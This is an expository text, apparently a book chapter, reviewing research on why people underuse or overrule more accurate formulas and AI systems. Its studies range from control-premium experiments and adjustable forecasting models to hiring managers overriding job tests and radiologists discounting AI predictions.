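People seem tempted to make exceptions to a rule that is wrong three times in ten. They often respond with probability matching, giving each answer about as often as they expect it to be right. A participant who does this follows the formula for 70 percent of the students and contradicts it for the other 30 percent, hoping to catch its mistakes.

Suppose a formula is right 70 percent of the time, and a participant follows it in 70 percent of cases and contradicts it in the rest. If the participant cannot tell where the mistakes are, they will follow the formula when it is right in 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, of cases, and contradict it when it is wrong in 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. They will be correct in 58 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent if they always followed the formula.

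The participants scored above 58 percent, so they can't all have been matching. If they chose their exceptions at random, each exception lowered the chance of a correct answer from 70 percent to 30 percent. Based on their scores, unpaid participants would then have contradicted the formula for about 10 percent of the students and paid participants for about 17.5 percent. If they had some skill at choosing exceptions, they must have made more of them to get the same scores.

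A little skill at spotting the formula's errors is not enough to make exceptions worthwhile. When there are only two possible answers, contradicting the formula helps only where the formula is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose a participant notices that the formula does worse with students whose grades are uneven, and is wrong for 45 percent of them. The participant has found a real weakness but should still follow the formula for those students, because following it would be right 55 percent of the time and contradicting it 45 percent.

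The participants could have accepted the 70 percent figure without seeing any of this. They might also have thought they could reach 75 percent themselves, since nobody had shown them a count of their own errors. Either way, they would have made an appraisal error rather than knowingly choosing the worse option.

### Feedback after each prediction

Outcome feedback, which tells people after each case whether they were right, may not help them discover that their exceptions do not work. Arkes and colleagues suggested that it encourages people to change strategy after an error, as Sieck and Arkes explain. When outcomes depend partly on chance, even the best strategy will often produce errors, so people who switch after each error may abandon it.

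A formula that is right 70 percent of the time has only a 17 percent chance of being right about all of the first five students. Suppose a participant contradicts it on the student after each mistake, and returns to it once it has been right again. If the mistakes come at random, the participant will contradict the formula for 30 percent of the students and will again be right only 58 percent of the time. The participant will be right in three in ten of these exceptions, which may be often enough to keep them looking for more.

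The evidence that outcome feedback does harm is mixed. Hammond, Summers and Deane found in 1973 that people did worse on a prediction task when they received it. In the first of Sieck and Arkes's experiments, 114 undergraduates judged 120 prospective jurors, some with outcome feedback and some without, and then all judged another 60 without it. Among those who could consult a statistical equation, people who had received feedback looked at its prediction for 30 percent of the jurors, compared with 43 percent for the others. That difference could have been chance, and both groups judged about 65 percent of the jurors correctly, compared with the 74 percent the equation alone would have got right.

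People seem to learn more from a comparison of overall results. In *Determinants of Decision Rule Use in a Production Planning Task* (1995), 157 people planned production in a simulation and could follow recommendations from a simple but powerful rule. Without further help, they underestimated the rule and did far worse than the rule would have. Showing people how well they would have done with the rule substantially increased their use of it and improved their decisions. Describing the rule's benefits had a less clear effect.

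The error counts that reduced disuse from 84 to 55 percent in the 2007 soldier experiment were the same kind of feedback. A total covers many cases, so one successful exception has little effect on it. Someone who sees only single outcomes has to tally them from memory, and may remember a successful exception better than several failed ones.

### Baseball knowledge and confidence

In Arkes and colleagues' second task, participants first took a quiz on the rules of baseball. They then had to say which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. For each player, they saw the batting average, home runs, runs batted in and the team's position in the standings. The researchers told participants that they would be right about 75 percent of the time if they always chose the player whose team had finished highest.

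People who had done poorly on the quiz relied more on this rule and picked significantly more winners than people who had done well. The more knowledgeable group was nevertheless more confident in its performance.

Contradicting a rule is riskier when there are three candidates, because a participant who correctly senses the rule is wrong must still choose between the other two. Someone who followed the rule 75 percent of the time and otherwise guessed between the remaining players would be right only about 59 percent of the time.

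Knowledge could have helped, since a fan who remembered who had won in a particular year had good reason to ignore the rule. But fans also know more about what makes a player valuable, so they can easily think of a reason why a player with 40 home runs must have beaten one from a better team. On balance, the knowledgeable participants would have done better to follow the rule more often.

In the baseball study, confidence and neglect of the rule went together, but Sieck and Arkes point out that this doesn't show that overconfidence, the obvious explanation, caused the neglect. Fans may have enjoyed picking winners, and picking them without help may have made them feel more confident. In a 1996 study of financial analysts, Whitecotton measured confidence before the main forecasting task and found that the more confident analysts relied less on a decision aid. Their confidence therefore can't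 have come from ignoring the aid during the task, but another factor, such as pride in their work, could have caused both their confidence and their lower reliance on the aid.

Sieck and Arkes tried to change participants' confidence to find out whether it matters in itself. On average, participants thought they had about a 76 percent chance of being right about each juror, which was some 13 points too high. After the first experiment, the researchers asked people who had used the equation how often they had been right about the jurors on whom they had disagreed with it. Those who had received no feedback estimated 61 percent, when the true figure was about 24 percent. Those who had received feedback estimated 49 percent, when the true figure was about 25 percent.

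These estimates measure appraisal error almost directly. There were only two possible answers, so whenever a participant and the equation disagreed, one of them had to be right. The instructions explained this, yet participants still estimated that they were right in about half or more of the disagreements.

Neither outcome feedback nor the calibration feedback in the second experiment, which compared people's confidence with their actual accuracy, lowered their confidence. The researchers also paid participants in that experiment, in case course credit had been too weak a motive, but the participants still seldom looked at the equation. In the third experiment, a stronger form of calibration feedback reduced overconfidence. People then relied more on the equation and judged the jurors more accurately.

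The third experiment is better evidence than the baseball study that overconfidence causes disuse, because the researchers changed what participants learned about themselves, and participants' use of the equation changed with it. The feedback could also have worked partly by giving participants the impression that they needed help. In the first experiment, people who thought well of statistics looked at the equation considerably more often, so a person who dislikes statistics might keep ignoring an equation even after becoming less confident in their own judgement.

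### Whether larger rewards would help

In their 2001 framework, Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that larger rewards would generally make people try harder and rely less on machines, but would have reduced disuse in the soldier experiments. The paid participants in the honours task behaved as the general prediction implies. They were still judging students, so they could respond to the money by working harder on each one. Participants in the soldier experiments had already finished their slides, so they could put extra effort only into deciding whether to rely on the machine.

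The framework counts only work on the task itself as effort, and leaves out the effort of deciding whether the person or the machine should do it. A larger reward might reduce disuse by getting people to put more effort into that decision. This would help a student who had skimmed the error counts, but not one who had read them carefully and still thought they were a better spotter than the machine.

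Camerer and Hogarth drew a similar distinction after reviewing 74 studies that varied how much people earned for performing well. They argued that extra effort helps only if people have the skills the task requires. In a study by Libby and Lipe, people tried to remember 28 items that an auditor might check. Those with a financial incentive recalled an average of 12.0 items, compared with 9.8 for those without one, but they did only slightly better at recognising items on a list (16.3 against 15.8). Trying harder helps people search their memory, but it does not help much when the best policy is to stop searching for exceptions and follow a formula.

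Their most common finding was that incentives made no difference to average performance. When incentives did matter, the change usually came from introducing a small payment where there had been none. Multiplying that payment by two, four or even 20 added little. If the same holds for delegation choices, larger rewards might have made little difference to Dzindolet and colleagues' soldier students, who already had something to gain. But the review was informal, and many of its studies concerned very different activities, such as trading and bargaining.

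Severe penalties can even make people less willing to settle on a good method. In a 1991 study by Hogarth and colleagues, people who faced stiff penalties for inaccurate forecasts experimented more and performed worse overall. A forecaster who has just lost money has more reason to try something new, even if the old method was the best available.

Many studies of how people work with AI offer no reward for accuracy. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 such studies that used online workers. Of the 88 that described the components of participants' pay, 41 mentioned a base payment but no bonus. Participants paid a flat fee lose no money by ignoring good advice, so their choices are a poor guide to what people do when accuracy matters to them.

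### Bonuses for working without the AI

Pay can also lower people's apparent reliance on a better machine by making it profitable to work alone. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to classify up to 30 distorted photographs in five minutes. For each photograph, participants saw an AI system's answer and how confident it was. They could accept that answer or classify the photograph themselves, in which case the AI's answer disappeared and they picked from 16 categories.

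The researchers randomly assigned participants to three pay schemes. In the first, every correct answer earned 6 pence, however the participant arrived at it. In the second, a correct answer earned 3 pence, plus another 3 pence if the participant had chosen to solve the problem. In the third, a correct answer also earned 3 pence, and the bonus for solving was 6 pence, but only for photographs on which the AI was less confident. Maximum earnings were £1.80 under each scheme.

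Holstein and colleagues defined reliance as the share of photographs for which people accepted the AI's answer without trying to solve the problem. The table covers the ten photographs on which the researchers expected the AI to do better than people.

| Pay scheme | Reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.734 | 0.814 |
| Bonus for solving any photograph | 0.297 | 0.841 |
| Bonus only where the AI was less confident | 0.523 | 0.871 |

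The bonuses probably did not cause widespread disuse, although the reliance figures alone suggest they did. Accuracy rose under both schemes, which would be strange if people had been rejecting good advice.

Part of the answer is that people who chose to solve had already seen the AI's answer, so they could enter it from memory and collect the bonus. Holstein and colleagues found that people gave the AI's answer after choosing to solve at a rate of 45 percent when every photograph carried a bonus, compared with 17 percent when none did. Some of these people must have reached the same answer independently. Others admitted copying it, including one who chose to solve "in order to receive the bonus" even when the AI was right.

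Suppose the AI has a 90 percent chance of being right about a photograph, and the participant has a 60 percent chance. With no bonus, accepting the AI's answer earns 5.4 pence on average and solving earns 3.6. With a 3-pence bonus on every photograph, accepting earns 2.7 pence, solving honestly earns 3.6, and copying the AI's answer after choosing to solve earns 5.4. Someone who wants to earn as much as possible should therefore choose to solve and then copy the AI's answer, even if they believe all of the AI's answers, unless they would rather save the few extra seconds than earn the bonus.

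This is a sensible response to the pay scheme and does not require an irrational preference for one's own judgement. People were randomly assigned to the three groups, which saw the same AI and the same kinds of photographs, so a dislike of AI cannot explain why reliance was so much lower in one group than another. If the result that counts is their own earnings, the people who did the task themselves to earn the bonus were not disusing the AI. An employer who cared only about accuracy might have wanted them to accept more of the AI's answers, but the employer's own bonus would have discouraged them from doing so.

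Accuracy across all the photographs was lower when every photograph carried a bonus (63.2 percent) than when none did (64.3 percent), because people also worked alone where this did not help. With the targeted bonus, accuracy was 65.3 percent, though people found the work more demanding and got through fewer photographs.

The group without a bonus offers better evidence of disuse. Its members turned down the AI's answer on about 27 percent of the photographs where the AI was the better judge, although solving these themselves took longer and paid nothing extra. But they had to use the AI's stated confidence to guess which photographs those were, and some may have clearly seen an object that most people found hard to recognise.

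## What people give up to keep the decision

A person may turn down a better machine simply because they want to make the decision themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues inferred this wish from students' written reasons, while economists have tried to measure it as a control premium, the amount of expected earnings a person gives up to make the decision personally. To measure this premium, a researcher has to know what the person expected to earn from each option.

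### Betting on oneself or on a partner

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants choose, for each bet, whether their payment would depend on their own answer to one quiz question or a partner's answer to another. If participants had maximized their expected earnings, based on their own estimates of who would be right, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of decisions, but they did so in 64.9 percent. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings to stay in control.

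An earlier working paper by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) describes the procedure. The 108 participants, mostly University of Delaware students, each had an anonymous partner who would take a different quiz of logic and reasoning questions. In the main conditions, 86 of them previewed every question on both quizzes for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that the quiz-taker would get it right. They learned about the bets only after making these estimates. Each bet paid $20 for a correct answer. The screen showed the participant's two estimates but not the questions, so participants had no new information for revising their estimates.

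Suppose a participant thinks she has a 60 percent chance of getting her question right and her partner has a 65 percent chance on his. Betting on herself is worth $12 on average and betting on him is worth $13, so she gives up $1 if she bets on herself. If she does so, but would switch to him if his chance were 70 percent and betting on herself cost her $2, control is worth between $1 and $2 to her. The researchers used switching points like this to estimate that participants would give up $1.19 on average to keep control. The estimate was $0.62 when the researchers assumed that participants who never knowingly took the worse bet would give up nothing.

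People varied widely around the average. Of the 69 people whose choices had a consistent switching point, 18 had a positive premium by the stricter method, averaging $3.02 among them. Another 45 had none, and six would have paid to avoid depending on themselves. People were also less likely to choose the worse bet when it meant giving up more. When the two estimates were more than 20 percentage points apart, nearly everyone took the better bet. When they were within ten points, people bet on themselves 66 percent of the time, although their estimates implied that they should do so 54 percent of the time.

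Participants' estimates allow the researchers to separate a wish for control from overconfidence. Each question was equally likely to be offered as a bet on oneself or on a partner, so people with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have bet on themselves half the time. In the main conditions, people who cared only about money but held the participants' beliefs would have bet on themselves 56.3 percent of the time. Participants actually did so 59.9 percent of the time. Overconfidence therefore accounts for about two thirds of the excess over one half, and the wish for control accounts for the rest. Without the estimates, a researcher might have attributed the whole excess to overconfidence.

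The published rate of 64.9 percent is higher than 59.9 percent and matches the rate the working paper gives for a separate group of 22 people, who saw the questions when they chose but never estimated any chances. If the published figure comes from that group, the comparison is between one group's choices and another group's beliefs. Owens and colleagues thought people in the main conditions were reluctant to take a bet the screen showed was worse, so the lower figure would understate the premium. But making estimates may also have made people less overconfident, in which case the higher figure overstates it.

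The way the researchers rewarded honest estimates could also have hidden part of the premium. They drew a percentage at random. If the participant's estimate was higher, the $20 depended on the quiz answer; otherwise it depended on a lottery with the drawn chance of winning. Someone who thinks she has a 60 percent chance of answering correctly does best by saying so, because she then gets the lottery whenever it offers better odds. But if she dislikes leaving her pay to a lottery, she might say 75 percent, and her wish for control would look like overconfidence. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* reports that people overstated their beliefs about themselves by 18 percent for this reason, and that at least 68 percent of apparent overconfidence was deliberate overstatement. Another version of the paper puts that share at 27 percent or more, so the distortion seems real but its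 size is uncertain.

People also know more about themselves than about a stranger, and may prefer the bet whose odds they understand. To test this, Owens and colleagues told some participants their partner's score on a practice quiz and the share of earlier participants who had answered the partner's question correctly. The average individual premium did not fall. However, across all choices in this group, people bet on themselves almost exactly as often as their estimates implied, partly because a few repeatedly chose their partner at a cost. The group had only 26 people, so the result is inconclusive.

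The partners were human, so a dislike of machines can't explain any of this premium. A premium of this size could still have led students to reject the soldier detector, since they typically gave up about 50 cents of an expected $4.50, or 11 percent, which is within the range the average quiz participant would pay. But by the stricter method, only about a quarter of quiz participants showed any premium, whereas most of the students kept their own answers. Control therefore explains only part of the disuse, unless it mattered to far more people in the soldier task.

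### Valuing control and overestimating it

The illusion of control is a mistaken belief that one's own involvement improves the odds. Ellen Langer demonstrated it in 1975 by changing details that did not affect people's chances. *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty* (2007) gives an example in which people responded differently to an uncertain prospect when unfamiliar symbols replaced the usual ones on a deck of cards.

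People can place a premium on control without overestimating their own chances. Suppose a bet pays $20, and a person believes they have a probability *p* of winning it themselves while their partner has a probability *q*. If control is worth an extra *c* dollars to them, the control premium is *c*, and they will bet on themselves when 20*p* + *c* is greater than 20*q*. The illusion of control instead raises *p* above its true value.

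For example, suppose two people each have a 50 percent chance of winning $20, and their partners each have a 55 percent chance. The first person wrongly believes that her chance is 60 percent, so she bets on herself and expects to win $12 on average. The second knows that his chance is 50 percent but bets on himself because he would pay $2 to stay in control. Both give up $1 on average. She has made an appraisal error, while his choice would count as an intent error but may not be an error at all.

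A feeling of competence can also make people bet on themselves. In experiments that Heath and Tversky published in 1991, people chose between betting on their own answers and betting on a random event whose probability matched their confidence in those answers. *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty* explains that they bet on their answers far more often when they felt confident. A desire for control alone would not explain this pattern, because someone who values control for its own sake should want it on hard questions too. These bets cost people 15 percent of their expected earnings, but they didn't know they were losing that much because they were overconfident.

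### Choosing between random shapes

People might want to make decisions that could earn them money but prefer to delegate those that could cost them money, since they would then have no bad choice of their own to regret. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot tested this with 50 participants in *The intrinsic value of choice* (2017). Each participant first made 120 choices between pairs of coloured shapes, looking for any rule that made some shapes better than others. There was no rule, and everyone was right half the time. In half the trials, a correct choice earned £10 and a wrong one earned nothing. In the other half, a wrong choice cost £10 and a correct one cost nothing.

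With each new pair, participants could then choose a shape themselves or delegate the choice to an adviser. The screen showed how often the adviser was right and what it charged, and participants paid the fee only if it was right. When a correct choice earned £10, delegating to an adviser that was right 90 percent of the time and charged £2 was worth an average of £7.20 (0.9 × £8), compared with £5 for choosing alone.

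Delegating was the better option in half the trials, but participants delegated in only 29 percent. When they stood to gain money, they kept 47 percent of the decisions they should have delegated and delegated only 5 percent of those they should have kept. The figures were almost identical when they stood to lose money, so fear of regret did not make them more willing to delegate.

Overconfidence explains a little of this, since participants thought they picked the right shape 57 percent of the time. After allowing for each person's belief, the researchers estimated that an adviser had to be worth £2.50 more than the person's own choice before the person was as likely to delegate as not. For losses, the figure was £3.53. Participants actually lost only about 70 pence per decision, because many of the advisers were poor or only slightly better than choosing alone. Their final pay included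 the average of ten decisions, so each person lost roughly 70 pence in total.

A premium of £2.50 on a £10 prize is equivalent to 25 percentage points of accuracy, compared with three to six points in the quiz experiment. The premium may be larger because delegating meant not choosing at all, whereas quiz participants answered all their questions whichever bet they took. People may also resent paying a fee. Participants knew the advisers were computer algorithms, and without a comparison group that had human advisers, we cannot tell whether some of the premium was due to a dislike of machines.

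The method of measuring beliefs may also have inflated the premium. Participants estimated their accuracy only once, at the end, but they could see each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate. Someone who thought they were right 57 percent of the time might have felt 80 percent sure about a particular pair. If they turned down an adviser worth £7 on that pair, they were following their beliefs, but the analysis would count it as paying for control. The quiz experiment avoided this problem because participants gave a separate estimate for every question.

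Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues concluded that people knew they were losing money. Participants' estimates of how often they had made the right decision about delegating were, on average, close to the true figure of about 74 percent. However, a person can admit to being wrong a quarter of the time without realising that nearly all of those mistakes were failures to delegate. The estimates therefore do not show that these were intent errors.

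### A model that people can adjust

If people want a say in the result, they should be more willing to use a machine whose answers they can change. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested this by having people forecast high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. The researchers told participants that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants chose between the model's forecasts and their own. They could earn up to $5 in the first study (288 participants) and up to 50 cents in the second (816 participants).

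| Study | Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 32% |
| 1 | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| 1 | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% |
| 2 | None | 47% |
| 2 | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 71% |
| 2 | Up to 5 percentiles on every forecast | 71% |
| 2 | Up to 2 percentiles on every forecast | 68% |

An adjustment of two percentiles can do little to reduce an average error of 17.5, so people do not seem to have wanted to correct the model's large mistakes. Those who could change a forecast by up to two percentiles changed it by only 1.3 on average. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* interprets results like these as a preference for authorship, a desire to have at least some effect on what happens.

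These studies do not show clearly how much people would give up for that preference. In the second one, about a fifth of participants would apparently accept a model they could change by two percentiles but reject one they could not change at all. They would have earned 20 cents with the model's typical error and 10 cents with the typical error of people who relied on themselves in a later study, so rejecting the model cost them about 10 cents. The researchers also did not record what participants expected to earn from each option before they chose, so some may have rejected the fixed model because they thought they could beat it.

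Letting people adjust the model improved accuracy mainly because more people used it. In a third study, 818 participants made a round of forecasts, learned how they had done, and then chose a method for a second round. In that round, those who used the model unchanged missed by 18.2 percentiles on average, those who could adjust it by up to ten percentiles missed by 17.9, those who could adjust it without limit missed by 20.3, and those who relied on themselves missed by 24.5.

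Suppose these errors applied to everyone in the second study. With 47 percent of people using a fixed model and the rest relying on themselves, the average error would be about 21.5 percentiles. With 71 percent using a model they could adjust by up to ten, it would be about 19.8. But if adjusting the model raised its users' error to 20.3, as it did when there was no limit, the benefit would disappear. (People chose their own methods in the second round, so some of the differences may reflect who chose what. In the first round, however, the researchers assigned the methods at random, and people who adjusted without limit again did worse than the model alone.)

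People want to adjust forecasts made by other people as well as those made by machines. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a model's forecasts and others another person's, and told everyone that the forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting participants change the forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who used the model's from 46 to 69 percent, and the share who used the person's from 21 to 41 percent. The increases were similar, and participants were more willing to use the model's forecasts than the person's whether or not they could adjust them.

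### Other ways of involving people

Adjustments can make a good model's forecasts worse, so researchers have looked for ways to involve people without letting them adjust the forecasts directly. In *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process*, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2022) had 157 students in Germany forecast share prices. Of the students who could not influence the algorithm, 44 percent used it, compared with 69 percent of those who could change each forecast by up to €5. A third group could instead decide once how much weight the algorithm gave to market sentiment, and 58 percent used it.

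The rise from 44 to 58 percent could be due to chance. The researchers advised managers to let people influence an algorithm's output instead of its settings, but their evidence for this is weak. With only about 52 students in each group, the difference between 58 and 69 percent could also be due to chance. Students also knew that sentiment had only a moderate effect on the price, so the setting may have seemed unimportant.

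Showing people how a model works has not proved a good substitute for letting them adjust it. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and time. Some saw graphs of how each factor affected the model's prediction. As in earlier studies, more people used the model when they could adjust it. The graphs had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Sixty-eight participants predicted more accurately than the model, and all but one had seen its predictions, so some people can improve on a model when they can see its answer.

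### Recommending prices or setting them

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, compared advice with full delegation in a market. Their 300 participants played sellers competing in pairs. In each round, both sellers set a price from 0 to 5, and the one with the lower price served all 60 simulated customers, who would pay up to 4. The algorithm charged 4 as long as its rival did, and dropped its price to 1 if the rival undercut it. One group of 100 had no algorithm. A second group could let it set all their prices for a whole match of many rounds, and a third could have it recommend prices that they were free to ignore.

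Over five matches, about 53 percent of sellers who were offered the chance to hand over their pricing did so, and about 82 percent of those offered recommendations accepted them. The share in individual matches ranged from 45 to 86 percent across the two groups and fell over time in both.

This gap reflects financial risk as well as any desire for control. Sellers can ignore recommendations at no cost, so even those who care only about profit have a reason to want them. Handing over the pricing was risky because some rivals repeatedly undercut the algorithm, let it punish them and then undercut it again. Sellers whose algorithm met this tactic earned about 21 points a round, compared with 90 for those whose algorithm faced other human rivals. Being allowed to change a forecast by two percentiles had almost no practical value, so people's preference for it is better evidence that they want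 a say for its own sake.

On average, sellers earned more when they let the algorithm set their prices. Against a rival who used the algorithm, they earned 120 points a round with it and 95 without it. Against a rival who set their own prices, they earned 57 with it and 50 without it. But each seller played only a few matches. In the first match, 59 percent of sellers who used the algorithm against a rival who didn't earned less than the average for matches in which neither seller used it. Some sellers may have stopped using the algorithm because they had done badly with it.

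Sellers who kept the final say often overrode the advice. When both sellers in a pair had chosen to receive recommendations, they earned about 69 points a round each, little more than half of what each earned when both handed over their pricing entirely. Their customers gained from the lower prices. Letting sellers override the algorithm attracted more users, but those users lost much of its benefit because, unlike most of the forecasters, they could depart from its advice as far as they liked.

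### Handing decisions to AI agents

People who ask an AI agent to make choices for them may misjudge how well it will do. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 US adults choose between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. An agent that saw only the person's 13 earlier choices matched 74 percent of their later ones, and an agent that saw only the instructions matched 71 percent.

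Most participants picked whichever of the two agents they thought would match them better, but they judged this so poorly that they picked the better agent no more often than if they had guessed. These wrong choices were appraisal errors. Someone who valued control for its own sake might have picked the agent that followed their written instructions even while expecting it to do worse, but few people seem to have done this. Participants could not turn down both agents, so the experiment cannot show what they would have given up to keep the decision.

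Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates beliefs about a machine's ability from dislike of the machine itself. Participants judged whether answers to economics questions were correct, and learned that the answers came from either human economists or AI chatbots. They did not systematically favour the human answers. They made the final judgement in either case, so they had no control to lose. The result fits the idea that people mind giving up a decision more than they mind who advises them, but does not test it directly.

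### Whether paying for control is a mistake

Owens and colleagues pointed out that people who lose money because of a mistaken belief are clearly worse off, while people who lose it because of a preference may not be. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues were less reassuring, writing that people who choose for themselves "can be losers, and knowingly so". They suggested that people value choice partly because what they choose for themselves usually suits them better than what others choose for them, and because acting for themselves teaches them which actions work. Neither benefit was available in their experiment, where outcomes were random and participants received no feedback while deciding whether to delegate. If participants kept the decision out of a habit that normally serves them well, their choice was closer to a mistake than to a considered preference, because the habit could not help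 them there.

One way to tell the two apart would be to show people what control had cost them and let them choose again. Someone who would pay the same 70 pence again has a preference, while someone surprised by the figure had misjudged the price. The third forecasting study came close to this, since participants learned how large their errors had been before choosing a method for the second round. Fewer than one in five then chose to rely entirely on themselves, and more than half chose to adjust the model's forecasts. Most people still wanted a say but did not insist on full control. But the researchers had not told them how much they would lose by making adjustments, so their choices do not show how much they would knowingly have given up.

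The preference for keeping the decision also varies from person to person, and some people may prefer to delegate. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* notes that delegating can cost people a sense of control but can also relieve them of responsibility for the outcome. A rule that made everyone delegate or made everyone decide would therefore impose a loss on people who prefer the other option. When a model is good, letting people make small adjustments is a useful compromise because it gives those who want a say some control without making the forecasts much less accurate.

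The case for respecting a control premium is strongest when the person who enjoys the control also pays for it. In the quiz and the shapes task, participants gave up only their own money. A manager who overrules a better forecast may get the same satisfaction at the employer's expense.

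## Hiring managers and doctors who overrule better predictions

Hiring managers and doctors often know things that a machine does not. A manager has interviewed the applicant, and a doctor may have read the patient's notes. This information can justify overruling a more accurate machine, so overruling it counts as disuse only when the results are worse than the machine's would have been.

Disappointing results can also come from unskilled use, in which people try to use a machine but get less from it than they could. If a doctor reads the right diagnosis on the screen and rejects it, that is disuse. But if the doctor's question was too vague to produce the right diagnosis, the doctor needs better training or software rather than more trust in the machine.

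### Exceptions to a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour at work. A formula based on how earlier workers had performed then rated each applicant green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). The firms encouraged managers to consider the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

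The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because new workers spent their first weeks in paid training and half of those who left did so within 99 days. The firms introduced the test at different locations on different dates, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without the test. Those hired with it stayed just over 25 percent longer, so the ratings contained useful information and managers made some use of it.

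Managers still hired many people with lower ratings. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager passed over a green applicant to hire a yellow one, or passed over a yellow or green applicant to hire a red one. Exceptions are easier to make in some groups of applicants than in others, so the researchers divided each manager's count by the largest number possible in that group.

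Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. The yellow hire counts as four exceptions because four green applicants were passed over. The maximum is 16 exceptions, which would result from hiring both red applicants ahead of the eight better-rated people. The manager's exception rate is 4/16, or 25 percent. The average rate in the study was 22 percent, and some managers consistently made more exceptions than others at the same location.

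### Whether the managers knew better

A manager might make exceptions because they learned something in an interview, favour people who share their interests, or place too much faith in a good first impression. Hoffman and colleagues modelled these possibilities by supposing that a manager values an applicant at (1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*, where *a* is the applicant's value to the firm, *b* is whatever else appeals to the manager, and *k* is the weight the manager gives to *b*. The manager sees *b* directly but has only an imperfect impression of *a*.

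Managers make more exceptions when they have better private information and when *k* is larger, but better information improves the quality of hires, while a larger *k* reduces it. If managers overruled the test only when they knew better, those who made more exceptions would be better informed, and their hires would stay longer. If their hires instead leave sooner, some of the exceptions must come from bias or mistakes.

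The researchers used data on about 91,000 hires by 445 managers to compare managers at the same location who faced similar groups of applicants. Hires stayed in the job about 6 percent less time when their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher. Locations with more exceptions also gained less from introducing the test. The estimates imply that stays rose by about 45 percent at a location one standard deviation below the average exception rate, but by only about 9 percent at a location one standard deviation above it.

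Nobody assigned managers to make more or fewer exceptions, so other differences between them could have influenced the result. The data recorded hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. But the finding held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely to happen.

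A more direct check compared people hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants whom the manager passed over that month but who started work later. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, though that estimate was imprecise. Compared with red applicants hired ahead of them, passed-over green applicants stayed about 14 percent longer and yellow applicants about 12 percent longer. This comparison is also imperfect, because the passed-over applicants who eventually got a job may have been better than those who never did.

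Managers who made more exceptions did not appear to get more productive workers in exchange for the higher turnover. At the six firms that supplied figures for output per hour, their hires produced slightly less, though the difference could have been due to chance.

These managers only had to read a colour to use the machine, so unskilled use is an unlikely explanation, and the results are good evidence of disuse in a real workplace. They do not show whether managers misjudged applicants or knowingly favoured people they liked, because *k* covers both. They also do not show that every exception was a mistake. None of the firms required managers to follow the test, so a strict rule might have done better or worse than allowing a few exceptions.

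Hoffman and colleagues warn against applying the result to all hiring. A manager's impressions may be more useful when the job is complex or involves teamwork. The managers in this study also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn that their exceptions had turned out badly.

### Radiologists with AI predictions

Radiologists have more expertise than these managers, and they often see information that an image-reading AI lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how well 227 professional radiologists combined such information with an AI's predictions (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026; first released in 2023). The radiologists read past patients' chest X-rays with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. For each possible condition, they reported how likely it was and whether they would recommend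 treatment or follow-up.

The AI had learned from about 224,000 chest X-rays and used only the image. The clinical history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which could change the diagnosis. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung probably means pneumonia in a patient with a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

Many of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. They measured accuracy as how often a radiologist or the AI, given one patient with a condition and one without, assigned the higher probability to the patient who had it. The AI did so 85 percent of the time, which made it more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. The best combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction would have reached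 88 percent.

That three-point gain supports the argument from private information. The clinical history also helped, since radiologists who saw it gave probabilities about 4 percent closer to the experts' answers.

Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though it moved their probability estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's. The researchers had told them how the AI performed compared with radiologists and shown them 50 examples of its output. In a survey afterwards, only 16 percent of participants thought the AI was inaccurate. Some radiologists could also earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this made no significant difference.

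### Underweighting the AI and counting evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues looked for the errors with a model based on odds, which are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would have a weight of 1 on both the AI's evidence (*b*) and their own (*d*), and would count only what the AI added to their own reading. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own.

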